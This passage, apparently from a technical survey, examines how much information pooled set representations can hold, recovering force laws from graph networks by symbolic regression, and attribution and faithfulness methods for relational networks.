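The example above needs the limit on size because a hundred pairs of the first type add up to 100, which is also the code for one pair of the second. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) gives an encoding that avoids such collisions by assigning each type a prime number and using the prime's logarithm as its code. With the primes 2, 3 and 5, the same scene gives the logarithm of 2³ × 3 × 5² = 600, and no other collection of these primes multiplies to 600. On a computer, both schemes are limited by the number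 of digits it can store. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven, so at two digits per type it can encode three types but not four.

### How many numbers the sum needs

A pooled vector has many positions, so it need not store everything in one number. It also should not rely on ever finer digits, because neural networks compute continuous functions, in which a small enough change to the input makes only a small change to the output. Wagstaff and colleagues therefore asked how many pooled numbers Deep Sets needs if the encoding and the readout are both continuous. They proved that M pooled numbers are enough to compute every continuous, order-independent function of up to M input numbers. With fewer than M, Deep Sets cannot compute some of these functions.

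M are enough because each number x can be encoded as (x, x², …, xᴹ), and the sum of these encodings determines the original numbers. For 2 and 5, the sum is (7, 29). Their product must be (7² − 29)/2 = 10, and 2 and 5 are the only two numbers that add to 7 and multiply to 10. The same method recovers larger collections using more powers.

To see why fewer can fail, suppose f computes the exact maximum from the sum for collections of every size. Two collections of equal size with the same sum must then have the same maximum. Removing that maximum subtracts the same code from both sums, so the remaining collections also have equal sums and therefore equal maxima. Repeating this shows that the two original collections are identical. A sum that yields the exact maximum therefore stores the entire collection, and no continuous encoding can fit M freely varying numbers into fewer than M. So even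 an aggregation as easy to describe as "the maximum" can leave a lot of information in the sum that the answer doesn't need.

The logarithm method can approximate the maximum with only one pooled number. Wagstaff and colleagues proved in 2021 that some other functions need more. Their example sorts the numbers from largest to smallest, then alternately adds and subtracts them. With fewer than M pooled numbers, the worst error is at least as large as it would be if the model always gave the same well-chosen answer.

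Wagstaff and colleagues also trained Deep Sets networks to find the median, the middle value of a collection. Widening the pooled vector reduced the error only up to a certain width, which grew roughly in line with the size of the collection but was always smaller than it. They explain that the networks had learned to estimate the median for the kinds of random numbers they were trained on, instead of computing it. The label "median" would correctly describe what such a network was trained to find, but not how it finds it.

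Objects in a scene each have several features, which makes the theory harder. Zweig and Bruna (2022), in *Exponential Separations in Symmetric Neural Networks*, constructed a function that a Relation Network can approximate efficiently but that requires exponentially many pooled values in Deep Sets. Their proof assumes very smooth activation functions, which excludes the common one that replaces negative values with zero. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features*, showed that without this assumption the number need not grow exponentially, because n⁴d² pooled values are enough for n objects with d features each. They did not examine how complex the readout network f has to be, and they warn that it may be very complex in practice. This complexity is the important drawback for interpretation, because the reasoning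 would then take place in f.

The newest bounds are much tighter. Sved, Nambiar and Siegel (2026) proved in *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* that Deep Sets needs at least d(n − 1) pooled numbers, and an earlier result by Dym and Gortler shows that 2nd + 1 are enough. Suppose six numbers describe a CLEVR shape (d = 6), two for its position and one each for colour, material, size and shape. For scenes of ten shapes (n = 10), the bounds are then 54 and 121. The Relation Network of 2017 pools 256 numbers, so it has room to pass a full description of such a scene to f. These theorems concern which weights could exist and don't establish whether training finds them.

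Less is known about encodings that take two objects at a time. Sved and colleagues proved that the required number of pooled values grows at least as fast as the square root of d(n − 2). The best upper bound is still the one for Deep Sets, which is much larger.

### What each kind of pooling leaves readable

In the scene with four objects, three of the six pairs match in shape and one matches in colour. If g has separate outputs for shape matches and colour matches, different pooling methods preserve different facts about those matches.

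| Pooling | Pooled vector | What one can read from it | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (3, 1) | How many pairs match | Which pairs match |
| Mean | (0.5, 0.17) | What share of pairs match | How many pairs there are |
| Maximum | (1, 1) | Whether any pair matches | How many match, and what share |
| Attention | Depends on the weights | Which pairs got the most weight | How many match |
| Fully learned | Depends on the learned operation | Nothing without further tests | Unknown |

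The first three rows follow Xu and colleagues, who rank the sum above the mean and the mean above the maximum by how many collections each can tell apart. The ranking can be reversed for readability. The digits of a sum can encode how many of each item a collection contains, which is hard to interpret, whereas a maximum over zeros and ones shows only whether at least one input is a one.

Readable sums are possible too, but they need more than one number. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) examines encodings in which one collection is contained in another exactly when its pooled vector is no larger in any position. The separate counts in the table have this property, so a change from (3, 1) to (4, 1) means that the scene has gained a same-shape pair. A single number cannot represent containment, because one of any two different numbers is larger, while two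 collections may each have something the other lacks. With the codes 1 and 100, a pair of the second type has the larger code but does not contain a pair of the first. Encodings that represent containment need many positions, and they sometimes do not exist when there are infinitely many possible items.

Pooling methods are also sensitive to different changes. Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*, added one extreme point to 3D shapes made of points. Accuracy fell by 20.1 percentage points with maximum pooling but only 2.0 with the mean. When they added a little noise to every word in film reviews, accuracy fell by 13.6 points with the mean and 4.8 with the maximum. A maximum comes from a single item, which makes it easy to trace but also lets one odd item determine it.

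Fully learned pooling is the hardest to interpret, although it did best at finding the second-smallest number. After the tournament network merges 7 and 3, its state should record both, but nothing in training makes it store them in a form a person could recognise. Ong and Veličković measured the network's answers but did not decode its states. One can still test directly whether grouping affects the result by merging the same items in different groupings.

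Attention weights, which look like the most readable option because they show each pair's share of the total, depend on how many other pairs there are. If one pair has a score of 5 and all the others score 0, its weight is 91% among 16 pairs and 3.5% among 4,096. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that as long as the scores stay within fixed limits, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows. A weight of 10% therefore has no fixed meaning across scenes of different sizes.

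Attention also loses the number of equally good candidates. In a card-game example from *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026), four equally good pairs of cards share almost all the weight, about a quarter each, and their weighted average is the same as for a single good pair. Mohsenvand's alternative keeps the best score and the number of candidates that tie for it, so the pooled quantities have a stated meaning.

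One test was to find the highest-priority item in a set. The network compares each item with its rivals, counts those that outrank it and picks the item with a count of zero. After training on sets of at most 16 items, it was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size tested, up to 16,384. A version trained with a soft count, which adds up graded scores instead of whole ones, fell to 42% at 4,096 items. When Mohsenvand switched that version to exact counting without changing its weights, its accuracy rose to at least 99.96% at every size, so the comparisons between pairs had been right and only the pooling had failed.

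For another task, chaining family relations such as "mother of", Mohsenvand proved that all 23 layers that had learned the task were correct, rather than only testing them. Each trained layer is equivalent to a finite table of rules, so a finite check of its weights can cover inputs of every size. The proofs assume that nobody is their own ancestor, and they do not check what a separate language model extracts from the sentences.

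## A test with known answers: forces between particles

Nobody knows what numbers the pair function g should return for two patches of a picture, so we can't check its relation vectors against correct answers. Simulated particles allow a better test because the experimenter knows the exact force between two particles, and the network is never given it. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained graph networks to predict how particles move and then looked for the forces in the relation vectors.

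Each simulation had four or eight particles, in two or three dimensions, moving under one of six force laws. Two of the laws were attractions that weaken with distance r, one as 1/r and the other as 1/r², like gravity. The other four covered electric charges, springs, damped springs, and a force that switches off when particles come within a set distance. Masses, starting positions and starting velocities were random.

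As usual in graph networks, the model sums relation vectors separately for each particle, here over its pairs with all the other particles. The readout network f then predicts the particle's acceleration from that sum and the particle's own properties. Newton's laws have the same structure: forces from the other particles add up to a net force, and dividing by the particle's mass gives its acceleration. Training rewarded only correct accelerations, so g did not have to output forces.

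Cranmer and colleagues treated the relation vectors in four ways:

- **Standard:** 100 numbers, with no further constraint.
- **Bottleneck:** only 2 or 3 numbers, matching the dimensions of the simulation.
- **L1:** 100 numbers, with a training penalty on their average absolute size. This pushes numbers that the network can do without towards zero.
- **KL:** 100 numbers, each drawn at random from a bell curve whose centre and width g sets. A penalty pulls every curve towards the same standard one, so a number that carries no information costs nothing.

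### Equal accuracy, different contents

To look for forces, they took the two or three numbers that varied most from pair to pair and tried to write each one as a weighted sum of the true force's components. (A closer match can't be expected, because f can undo any mixing of the numbers.) R² is the share of a number's variation that this fit accounts for, from 0 to 1. Each table cell gives R², then the average error of the predicted accelerations on new simulations.

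| Simulation | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 / 0.047 | 1.000 / 0.046 | 1.000 / 0.045 | 0.883 / 1.7 |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036 / 0.11 | 0.995 / 0.11 | 1.000 / 0.090 | 0.214 / 3.8 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 / 0.077 | 1.000 / 0.069 | 1.000 / 0.079 | 0.796 / 3.5 |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 / 0.051 | 1.000 / 0.050 | 1.000 / 0.055 | 0.332 / 3.5 |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 / 1.6 | 0.993 / 1.6 | 0.990 / 1.2 | 0.770 / 9.3 |
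| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 / 4.0 | 0.994 / 3.6 | 0.977 / 3.4 | 0.214 / 9.8 |
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 / 49 | 0.947 / 50 | 0.004 / 52 | 0.185 / 60 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 / 1.2 | 0.980 / 0.99 | 0.002 / 0.94 | 0.425 / 4.2 |

In the first row (2D springs), the standard, bottleneck and L1 networks have almost the same error, so nobody could tell them apart by their predictions. But the relation vectors in two of them match the forces except for the choice of axes, while the most active numbers in the third look nothing like forces. The KL network's numbers follow the forces fairly well, but its error is 36 times that of the standard network, perhaps because of the random noise in its relation vectors.

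Information about the forces can be present even when R² is low. Suppose the first number is F + 10h, where F is a force component and h is something irrelevant that varies as much as F does, and the second number is 10h. The readout network can recover F exactly by subtracting the second number from the first. But F accounts for only 1/101 of the variation in the first number and none in the second, so the test would return values of about 0.01 and 0. The force could also be encoded in some of the other 97 or 98 numbers, which the test leaves out. The standard column does rule out the simple reading that the largest numbers are the forces.

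The L1 penalty failed on charged particles, with R² of 0.004 in two dimensions and 0.002 in three. In three dimensions, that network also had the lowest error of the four, so the failure couldn't be detected from its accuracy. Cranmer and colleagues don't explain the failure. Near-collisions, which produce enormous forces, can't be the whole reason, because they also occur under the 1/r² law, where the same penalty worked.

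### Why the right width should produce forces

The bottleneck's success has a mathematical explanation, which Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, first gave as a "non-rigorous" sketch. Take one particle and hold its own properties fixed, so that f depends only on the sum of the relation vectors. Ignore mass, so that f should return the net force. If a single neighbour sends the vector m₁ and exerts the force F₁, a perfect network must satisfy f(m₁) = F₁. A different neighbour alone gives f(m₂) = F₂. With both present, the forces add up, so

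f(m₁ + m₂) = F₁ + F₂ = f(m₁) + f(m₂)

A continuous function with this property is linear, so f multiplies the vector by some matrix B. Forces can point in any direction, so B must be able to produce every direction. If relation vectors and forces have the same number of components, B therefore has an inverse, and m = B⁻¹F. Each component of a relation vector is then a fixed weighted sum of the force's components.

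The argument assumes perfect predictions for any number of particles, including two, but the simulations had four or eight. With four particles, each one receives three relation vectors, so g could add 5 to every vector and f could subtract 15 without affecting any prediction. The step of the argument that uses a single neighbour would then fail. Cranmer and colleagues allow for such a constant when they judge the recovered formulas, and several of the formulas contain a small one.

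B may also differ from particle to particle, which we miss if we hold the particle's own properties fixed. This variation appeared when *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) repeated the experiment. The pair function can return forces, which f divides by the particle's mass, or accelerations, which f passes on unchanged. The paper's formulas for springs and charges describe forces. Under the 1/r and 1/r² laws, the force is proportional to both masses, but the formulas leave out the receiving particle's mass, so they describe accelerations. Both options can give the same predictions, so the predictions can't determine whether the relation vector represents a force or an acceleration.

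The argument also needs relation vectors of the right width. With 100 numbers, B has no unique inverse, and the L1 penalty only encourages the network to use few of them. The 2019 paper describes how a network with wide vectors could "cheat" by having g copy the sending particle's properties into the vector and f compute the forces itself. To test this, Cranmer and colleagues trained networks of different widths on four or six bodies under a 3D 1/r² law and then added more bodies. The error grew sharply for networks with more than three numbers per vector and less for those with two or three. This fits the cheating explanation, but they did not look inside the wide networks to confirm it.

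### From relation vectors to a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces given inputs and outputs, so unlike measuring R², it does not require knowing the true force. Cranmer and colleagues mostly used a program called eureqa, which combines variables, constants and operations at random, keeps the formulas that fit best, alters them and repeats. They gave it 5,000 examples of the inputs to g, each paired with the number in the relation vector that varied most.

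The network makes this search feasible by splitting the problem. If g and f each have a billion candidate formulas, searching for them one at a time means considering two billion formulas instead of 10¹⁸ combinations. When Cranmer and colleagues ran eureqa directly on the raw data for six particles, it found only meaningless formulas that fitted badly.

For the 2D bottleneck network under the 1/r law, the search produced these candidates, among others. Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical gaps between the particles, and m₂ is the mass of the sending particle.

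| Formula | Complexity | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| −34.8 Δx / r² | 8 | 31.17 |
| −15.6 m₂Δx / r² | 10 | 7.93 |
| (10.7 Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r² | 14 | 2.48 |
| (4.59 m₂Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r² | 16 | 0.47 |
| (4.55 m₂Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r² − 0.238 | 18 | 0.42 |

The selection rule picks the fourth formula, which has the largest proportional drop in error per unit of added complexity. Dividing Δx and Δy by r gives the direction to the other particle, and dividing by r again gives the 1/r law. The coefficients 4.59 and −15.5 determine how this number in the relation vector combines the vertical and horizontal components. The second number combines them differently.

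Across the eight simulations in the earlier table, the search recovered the right law from all eight bottleneck networks, six L1 networks, four KL networks and none of the standard networks. The two L1 failures were again the simulations with charges. In one formula from a standard network, the strength of the force depended on whether the other particle was above or below. That is not the law of the simulation, though it may be a fair description of the one number the formula was fitted to. The count also depends somewhat on the search program. The 3D springs under KL count as a success in this tally, which used a newer program called PySR, but appear elsewhere in the paper as an example of failure.

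A variant of the network handled charges by adding up energies instead of forces. Its pair function returned a single number, from which the search recovered the correct energy, proportional to q₁q₂/r for charges q₁ and q₂. The formula also had extra terms that depended only on the charges. Because these terms don't change with position, they don't affect the motion, so training didn't penalize them.

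### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then tried the method where nobody knew the answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is, using the masses, positions and velocities of the halos nearby. The data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos. Under the L1 penalty, only one of the 100 numbers in the relation vector still varied noticeably. Symbolic regression on g and on f, put together, gave

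δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

Here δᵢ is the excess density at halo i, the M's are masses, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and the C's are constants that Cranmer and colleagues refitted to the data. The new formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. The new formula has seven adjustable constants and the old one has three, so some improvement was to be expected.

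The fitted value of C₇ is 20.3, so beyond a certain radius, doubling the distance cuts a neighbour's contribution by a factor of about a million. Within that radius, distance hardly matters. Although the formula looks unusual, its sum is therefore close to the total mass inside a sphere, which is also what the hand-made formula calculates.

For a test on denser regions, Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest fifth of the halos and trained a new network on the rest. The formula they extracted from it had the same form as before.

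| Average error | Regions like the training data | Held-out dense regions |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network's error more than doubled on the dense regions, while the formula's rose by a tenth. This is good evidence for using the formula there, although it comes from one dataset split one way. It is weaker evidence that the formula explains the network. The network is clearly more accurate on familiar regions, so it must compute something the formula leaves out, and the formula does better on dense regions because its predictions differ from the network's. Someone who relied on the network and used the formula to understand it would have expected an error near 0.09 on the dense regions and got 0.142.

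### The method in 2026

Tan and colleagues released SymTorch, software that automates the procedure for any part of a network and can replace that part with the formula. The new version of the particle experiment adds a fifth treatment, pruning, which starts with 100 numbers and removes the least variable ones during training. They present pruning as a way to avoid having to know the right width in advance, but as they describe it, the pruning continues until the width matches the system's.

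The 2026 tests covered four laws in two dimensions, with two numbers to explain per relation vector, giving eight formulas per treatment. Counting near misses, such as a missing component or a stray constant, bottleneck and pruning each gave the right form for all eight, L1 for six, and KL and standard for four each. So unconstrained networks do sometimes have a force-like number among their most important ones, though none did in 2020. The KL network succeeded on the 2D 1/r law and failed on 1/r² in 2020, but did the reverse in 2026, so success with one trained network doesn't guarantee success with the next.

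Tan and colleagues also found the dark matter pattern in the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. The formulas extracted from a network were not the true Lorenz equations. They had nearly twice the network's squared error on the training trajectory, but much lower average error than the network on 200 other trajectories.

All of these tests except dark matter had a short law behind the data. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (Yao, Reuter and Xu, 2026) studies problems in chemistry and materials where no short law is known. Its method searches for a suitable graph network, replaces each learned function with a formula, and then prunes the result. The hardest task was to predict how strongly complicated molecules bind to metal surfaces. Reducing the model to a formula with two main terms raised the typical error from 0.21 to 0.66 electronvolts. Symbolic regression without any network reached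 0.69, so the network contributed very little to a formula this short. A formula with 30 terms lowered the error to about 0.47. Versions with more than 800 coefficients came closer to the network's accuracy, but few people could read a formula that long.

Yao and colleagues add that a short formula can still be hard to interpret if it nests one operation inside another. Their own terms are easier to trace, because each specifies which atoms it compares and how it pools them. For the binding problem, one term takes the lowest score among each atom's neighbours and averages these scores over all the atoms. Chemists have no name for this quantity, but the rule for computing it is fixed.

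Short formulas can also mislead by describing the data too narrowly. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data*, applied the approach to waves and fluids measured on a coarse grid. For the wave data with 0.2% noise, they recovered sin(πx) sin(πy) cos(πt) almost exactly. This formula describes only the standing wave that generated the data, whereas the wave equation covers all waves. The readout network's inputs included position and time, so it could learn that particular wave without learning how neighbouring points affect each other.

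Their fluid example was a swirl that keeps its shape while slowing by about 1% per time step. The recovered rule multiplies the old velocity by a constant, which should be 0.99005. At noise levels of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, the constant for horizontal velocity was 0.99006, 0.99001 and 0.98970. Across these levels, the formula for the first number in the relation vector changed from a difference between a vertical and a horizontal velocity to an expression with a cosine, and then to a difference between two horizontal velocities. This formula could vary so much without harming the predictions because the formula for f gives the relation vectors very little weight, and in the noise-free case leaves them out altogether. The recovered rule describes a constant rate of decay for a single swirl and would fail for a flow that changes shape, so it falls well short of the fundamental laws of conservation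 and dissipation that Chen and colleagues conclude their method captures.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

A network may not use a short law even when that law generated all its training data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits generated by Newton's law of gravity. The model learned to predict the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor, and symbolic regression on them produced a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each sample of solar systems.

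They backed this up with what they call an inductive bias probe, which trains copies of the model on many small, invented datasets. In each dataset, the right answer depends only on the state that matters in Newton's theory, such as the planets' relative positions, velocities and masses. After this training, a model that relies on this state should make similar predictions for situations with similar states. The transformer did so only weakly. The probe measures only which situations the model treats alike, so mixing the model's internal numbers does not affect the result, but the probe also can't show what any of those numbers stands for.

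Vafa and colleagues extracted their formulas from the model's outputs after further training, while Cranmer and colleagues extracted theirs from inside g, so the two results don't contradict each other. The tasks also differed. Cranmer's networks received the masses and had to predict accelerations, which are net forces divided by mass. The transformer had to predict the next position from a long list of earlier ones. An ellipse is enough for that, and Kepler used ellipses to predict the planets' positions decades before Newton explained them with a force.

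Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the transformer's failure to two design choices, one of which was how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own learned list of numbers, so the lists for neighbouring positions were unrelated at the start of training. After training, the best weighted sum of those numbers still matched the true coordinate with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without a reliable map of positions, a model can't work out distances or a force that depends on them.

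The other choice was how many past positions the model could use. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simpler, idealised orbits, using plain coordinates and adding noise to the inputs during training to keep errors from building up. With a long history, the model fitted ellipses. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, its internal numbers came to represent forces. Fitting an ellipse takes several points. In Newton's theory, the current position and the one before it are enough to determine the next if the time step is short.

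Much like the bottleneck, the short history removes an alternative way to get the right answer. The people who chose these restrictions already knew that a force in a plane has two components and that motion depends on the immediate past. The L1 penalty requires less prior knowledge, but it is also the treatment that failed on charges, even though accuracy did not drop.

A short and accurate formula therefore requires a short law, but a short law doesn't guarantee that the formula can be found inside a network. In the particle experiments, the effects of pairs also added up, matching the module's pooling, and the training target was close to the quantity of interest. Conditions are less favorable for questions about pictures. "Same size" is a simple rule, but the Relation Network applies g to patches instead of whole shapes, and no law of addition links the relation vectors to an answer such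 as "yes". It also has 256 numbers per relation vector and no penalty on them, so it most resembles the standard treatment, from which Cranmer and colleagues recovered no laws.

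## Finding which objects and pairs influenced an answer

Attribution scores how much each pair, object or pixel contributed to a particular answer, even if no formula describes the relation vectors. It doesn't require those vectors to mean anything, so it works even on the Relation Network for pictures.

### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score of the answer the network chose and works backwards. At each layer, it divides each number's share of that score among the numbers used to compute it, in proportion to how much each contributed.

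Suppose a single number describes each object: 1 for a cylinder, 1 for a cube and 0 for a sphere. For objects with numbers a and b, the pair function g returns (a + 2b, a). The readout network f doubles the first pooled number and adds the second to give the score for "yes". If the outputs for two pairs sum to the pooled vector (4, 2), the score is 2 × 4 + 2 = 10. Tracing the score back through f assigns 8 of the 10 to the first pooled number and 2 to the second. Tracing back through the sum then divides these amounts between the pairs.

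| Pair | Relation vector | From the first number | From the second number | Pair's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (cylinder, cube) | (3, 1) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| (cylinder, sphere) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | (4, 2) | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The first pair supplied 3 of the 4 in the first position, so it gets 6 of the 8. In g, the cylinder contributed 1 of that 3 and the cube 2, so the cylinder gets 2 of the 6 and the cube gets 4. Repeating this for every entry gives the cylinder a total of 6, the cube 4 and the sphere 0. The second pair has a score of 3 although its sphere contributed nothing, because g also passes on information about the cylinder alone. In a real network, the procedure continues through the filters of the image network to the pixels, where the scores form a heatmap.

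Negative contributions complicate this. If f subtracts the second pooled number instead of adding it, the score is 8 − 2 = 6. Under a rule that keeps negative contributions, the pairs get 5 and 1. A rule that ignores them assigns all 6 to the first pooled number, so the pairs get 4.5 and 1.5.

The second rule also depends on how g encodes its output. If g mixes its two numbers with the matrix A from the earlier example and f undoes the mixing, every answer stays the same. The first rule still gives 5 and 1, but the second now gives 4.2 and 1.8. Terms that cancel in the sum can also move a score from (a, b) to (b, a), so it is better to add the scores for the two orders than to read them separately.

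### Heatmaps with a known target

Arras and colleagues rebuilt the Relation Network to test which heatmap methods highlight the right part of a picture. Their dataset, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 new pictures, 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones. A simple question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", concerns one object. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

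The picture generator supplies the exact outline of every shape, so Arras and colleagues could measure how much of a heatmap's total fell on the relevant shape. That shape covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels on average, so an evenly spread heatmap would score about 0.03. They compared ten methods, seven of which are shown here, using only questions that the network had answered correctly.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | On the target shape | On any shape |
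|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | Divides the answer's score backwards | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up the score's sensitivity along a path from a blank image to the real one | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the sensitivity over noisy copies of the picture | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | Traces sensitivity backwards, dropping negative signals | 0.58 | 0.72 |
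| Gradient | Sensitivity of the score to a small change in the pixel | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the last layer of the image network by its gradients | 0.09 | 0.32 |

These are best-case numbers, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by checking them against the outlines, which nobody has for an ordinary picture. For relevance propagation and several other methods, the best setting squared the scores before adding them up, which gives the strongest pixels more weight. A second measure avoids this extra weighting by taking as many of the top-scoring pixels as the target shape contains and calculating the fraction that lie on it. On this measure, relevance propagation scores 0.72, integrated gradients 0.53 and gradient times input 0.31.

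Integrated gradients depends heavily on the blank image, or baseline. It scored 0.27 on the target shape with a black baseline, which the method's inventors used, and 0.71 with a uniform image in the average colour of the training pictures. The method multiplies each pixel's sensitivity by its difference from the baseline. The ground in CLEVR is grey, so a grey baseline almost guarantees it low scores, however the network uses it. This probably accounts for part of the 0.97 in the last column.

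Relevance propagation has a similar weakness. Its best version ignores negative contributions in the hidden layers, so its scores can change when g encodes the same information differently. The rule that keeps negative contributions doesn't have this problem in the two-pair example, but it did very badly on the pictures when Arras and colleagues applied it in every layer.

Other tests have ranked the methods almost in reverse. Arras and colleagues describe an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues that checked whether heatmaps change when the network's weights are randomized. Guided backpropagation failed, while the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. A heatmap that only highlights shapes could fail this check and still look convincing. CLEVR-XAI partly guards against that, because the question selects one shape out of six or seven. Relevance propagation put 0.85 on that shape and about 0.11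 on all the others combined, which is good evidence that its heatmaps depend on the question, at least in this 12-layer network.

Heatmaps are also useful when the network is wrong. When asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown", and the heatmap highlighted a small brown cylinder, so the network seems to have failed to find the right object. In another picture, the network called a red ball brown although 88% of the relevance was on the ball. Here it seems to have failed to recognise the colour, but the heatmap doesn't show why.

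### Questions that involve relations

None of the simple questions involves a relation between objects, so the 0.85 doesn't cover relational reasoning. The complex questions do involve relations, but it is less clear which objects their heatmaps should highlight. Arras and colleagues used three definitions of the relevant objects, based on the program behind each question.

One question is about objects the same size as a shiny sphere. The strictest definition includes only the sphere, because the question refers to it specifically. The next adds the three other small objects, which match its size. The broadest adds a large shiny cylinder, because the program searches all the shiny objects to find the sphere.

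| Definition of the relevant objects | Average number of objects | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singled out by the question | 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Also the last set of objects the program finds | 2.5 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Every object the program selects at any step | 4.8 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| All objects in the scene | 6.5 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Relevance propagation does nearly as well here as on simple questions, even with the strictest definition of which objects are relevant. The broadest definition is much less demanding, since it counts about three quarters of the objects in a typical scene as relevant. Arras and colleagues left out counting questions, where the network was weakest, and questions about whether something exists whose correct answer is "no". When the answer is "no", no shape matches the description, so there is nothing for a heatmap to highlight.

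The definitions follow the steps of the program, but the network never received the program and may have found the answer another way. A heatmap that highlights the "wrong" objects could therefore be accurate if the network used an unexpected method.

### Removing pairs

Because the module works on pairs, we can test it more directly by removing a pair than by studying pixels. We leave one pair out of the sum, run f again and record how far the score drops. In the first example above, removing the pair of cylinder and cube lowers the score from 10 to 3, and removing the other pair lowers it from 10 to 7. These drops of 7 and 3 match the scores from relevance propagation.

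They agree because f was a weighted sum. Suppose instead that f computes "at least one pair matches", and two pairs match. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both get a score of zero, although removing both would change the answer. Gradients are also zero, because a slightly larger or smaller sum gives the same answer. Relevance propagation without negative contributions gives each pair half the relevance. All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things.

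This kind of redundancy is likely in the Relation Network for pictures, because the comparison of two large shapes can be spread over many pairs of cells. One would have to remove all of those pairs together to test whether the comparison mattered. But f was trained only on sums over the full set of pairs, so a change in the answer might mean that the missing pairs mattered, or just that f responds unpredictably to an unfamiliar sum.

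*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) looks for a small part of a graph that is enough to preserve the prediction, instead of removing pairs one at a time. Testing every part is impractical, since a graph with just 30 edges has about a billion subsets of edges. The method instead gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 that scales how much the edge counts. It tunes these weights to keep the predicted answer likely, with a penalty on their total, and then discards the edges with low weights. The same procedure can mask individual features of the objects.

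Ying and colleagues tested the method on artificial graphs in which a planted pattern determined the right label. It recovered the pattern up to 43.0% more accurately than the alternatives. The test assumes that a network with the right labels used the planted pattern to get them. The method also doesn't resolve the case of two matching pairs. Either pair alone preserves the answer, so the penalty favours keeping only one, and the answer doesn't determine which.

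### Following paths through several layers

In a graph network with several rounds of messages, an object can influence the answer through a chain of other objects. Scores for single edges don't show which chains mattered. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) extends relevance propagation to score each walk, a sequence with one object per layer. The method starts from the answer and keeps only the relevance that passes through the walk's object in the last layer. It then keeps only the part of that relevance that passes through the walk's object in the layer before, and repeats this step back to the input.

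A network with L layers and M objects has up to M^(L+1) walks (*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, 2026). With one layer, a walk is an ordered pair, so 10 objects give 100 walks. With four layers, they give up to 100,000. Scoring every walk quickly becomes impractical, so *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) introduced a faster search for the highest-scoring ones. The search is exact for walks through individual units of the network, but only approximate for walks through whole objects.

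A walk shows the route that information took, such as from one atom to its neighbour and then to the next, but not what the network computed at each step.

### Are the explanations faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it identifies the parts of the input that the network used. Researchers usually test whether the identified parts are sufficient, meaning that changing everything else leaves the output the same, and necessary, meaning that changing them alters the output. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) combines the two measures into one score, using an average that is low whenever either is low.

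This standard is strict. When two pairs match, an explanation that lists only one of them is sufficient but not necessary, because removing that pair doesn't change the answer. Its score is therefore zero. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that for some tasks, minimal explanations of this kind always have zero faithfulness.

Azzolin and colleagues also found that the result depends on how one changes the input. They proved that an explanation can score well under one set of changes and as badly as possible under another. In an experiment with three graph networks, using a different kind of change altered how the networks ranked, although the gaps between them were often no larger than the variation between training runs.

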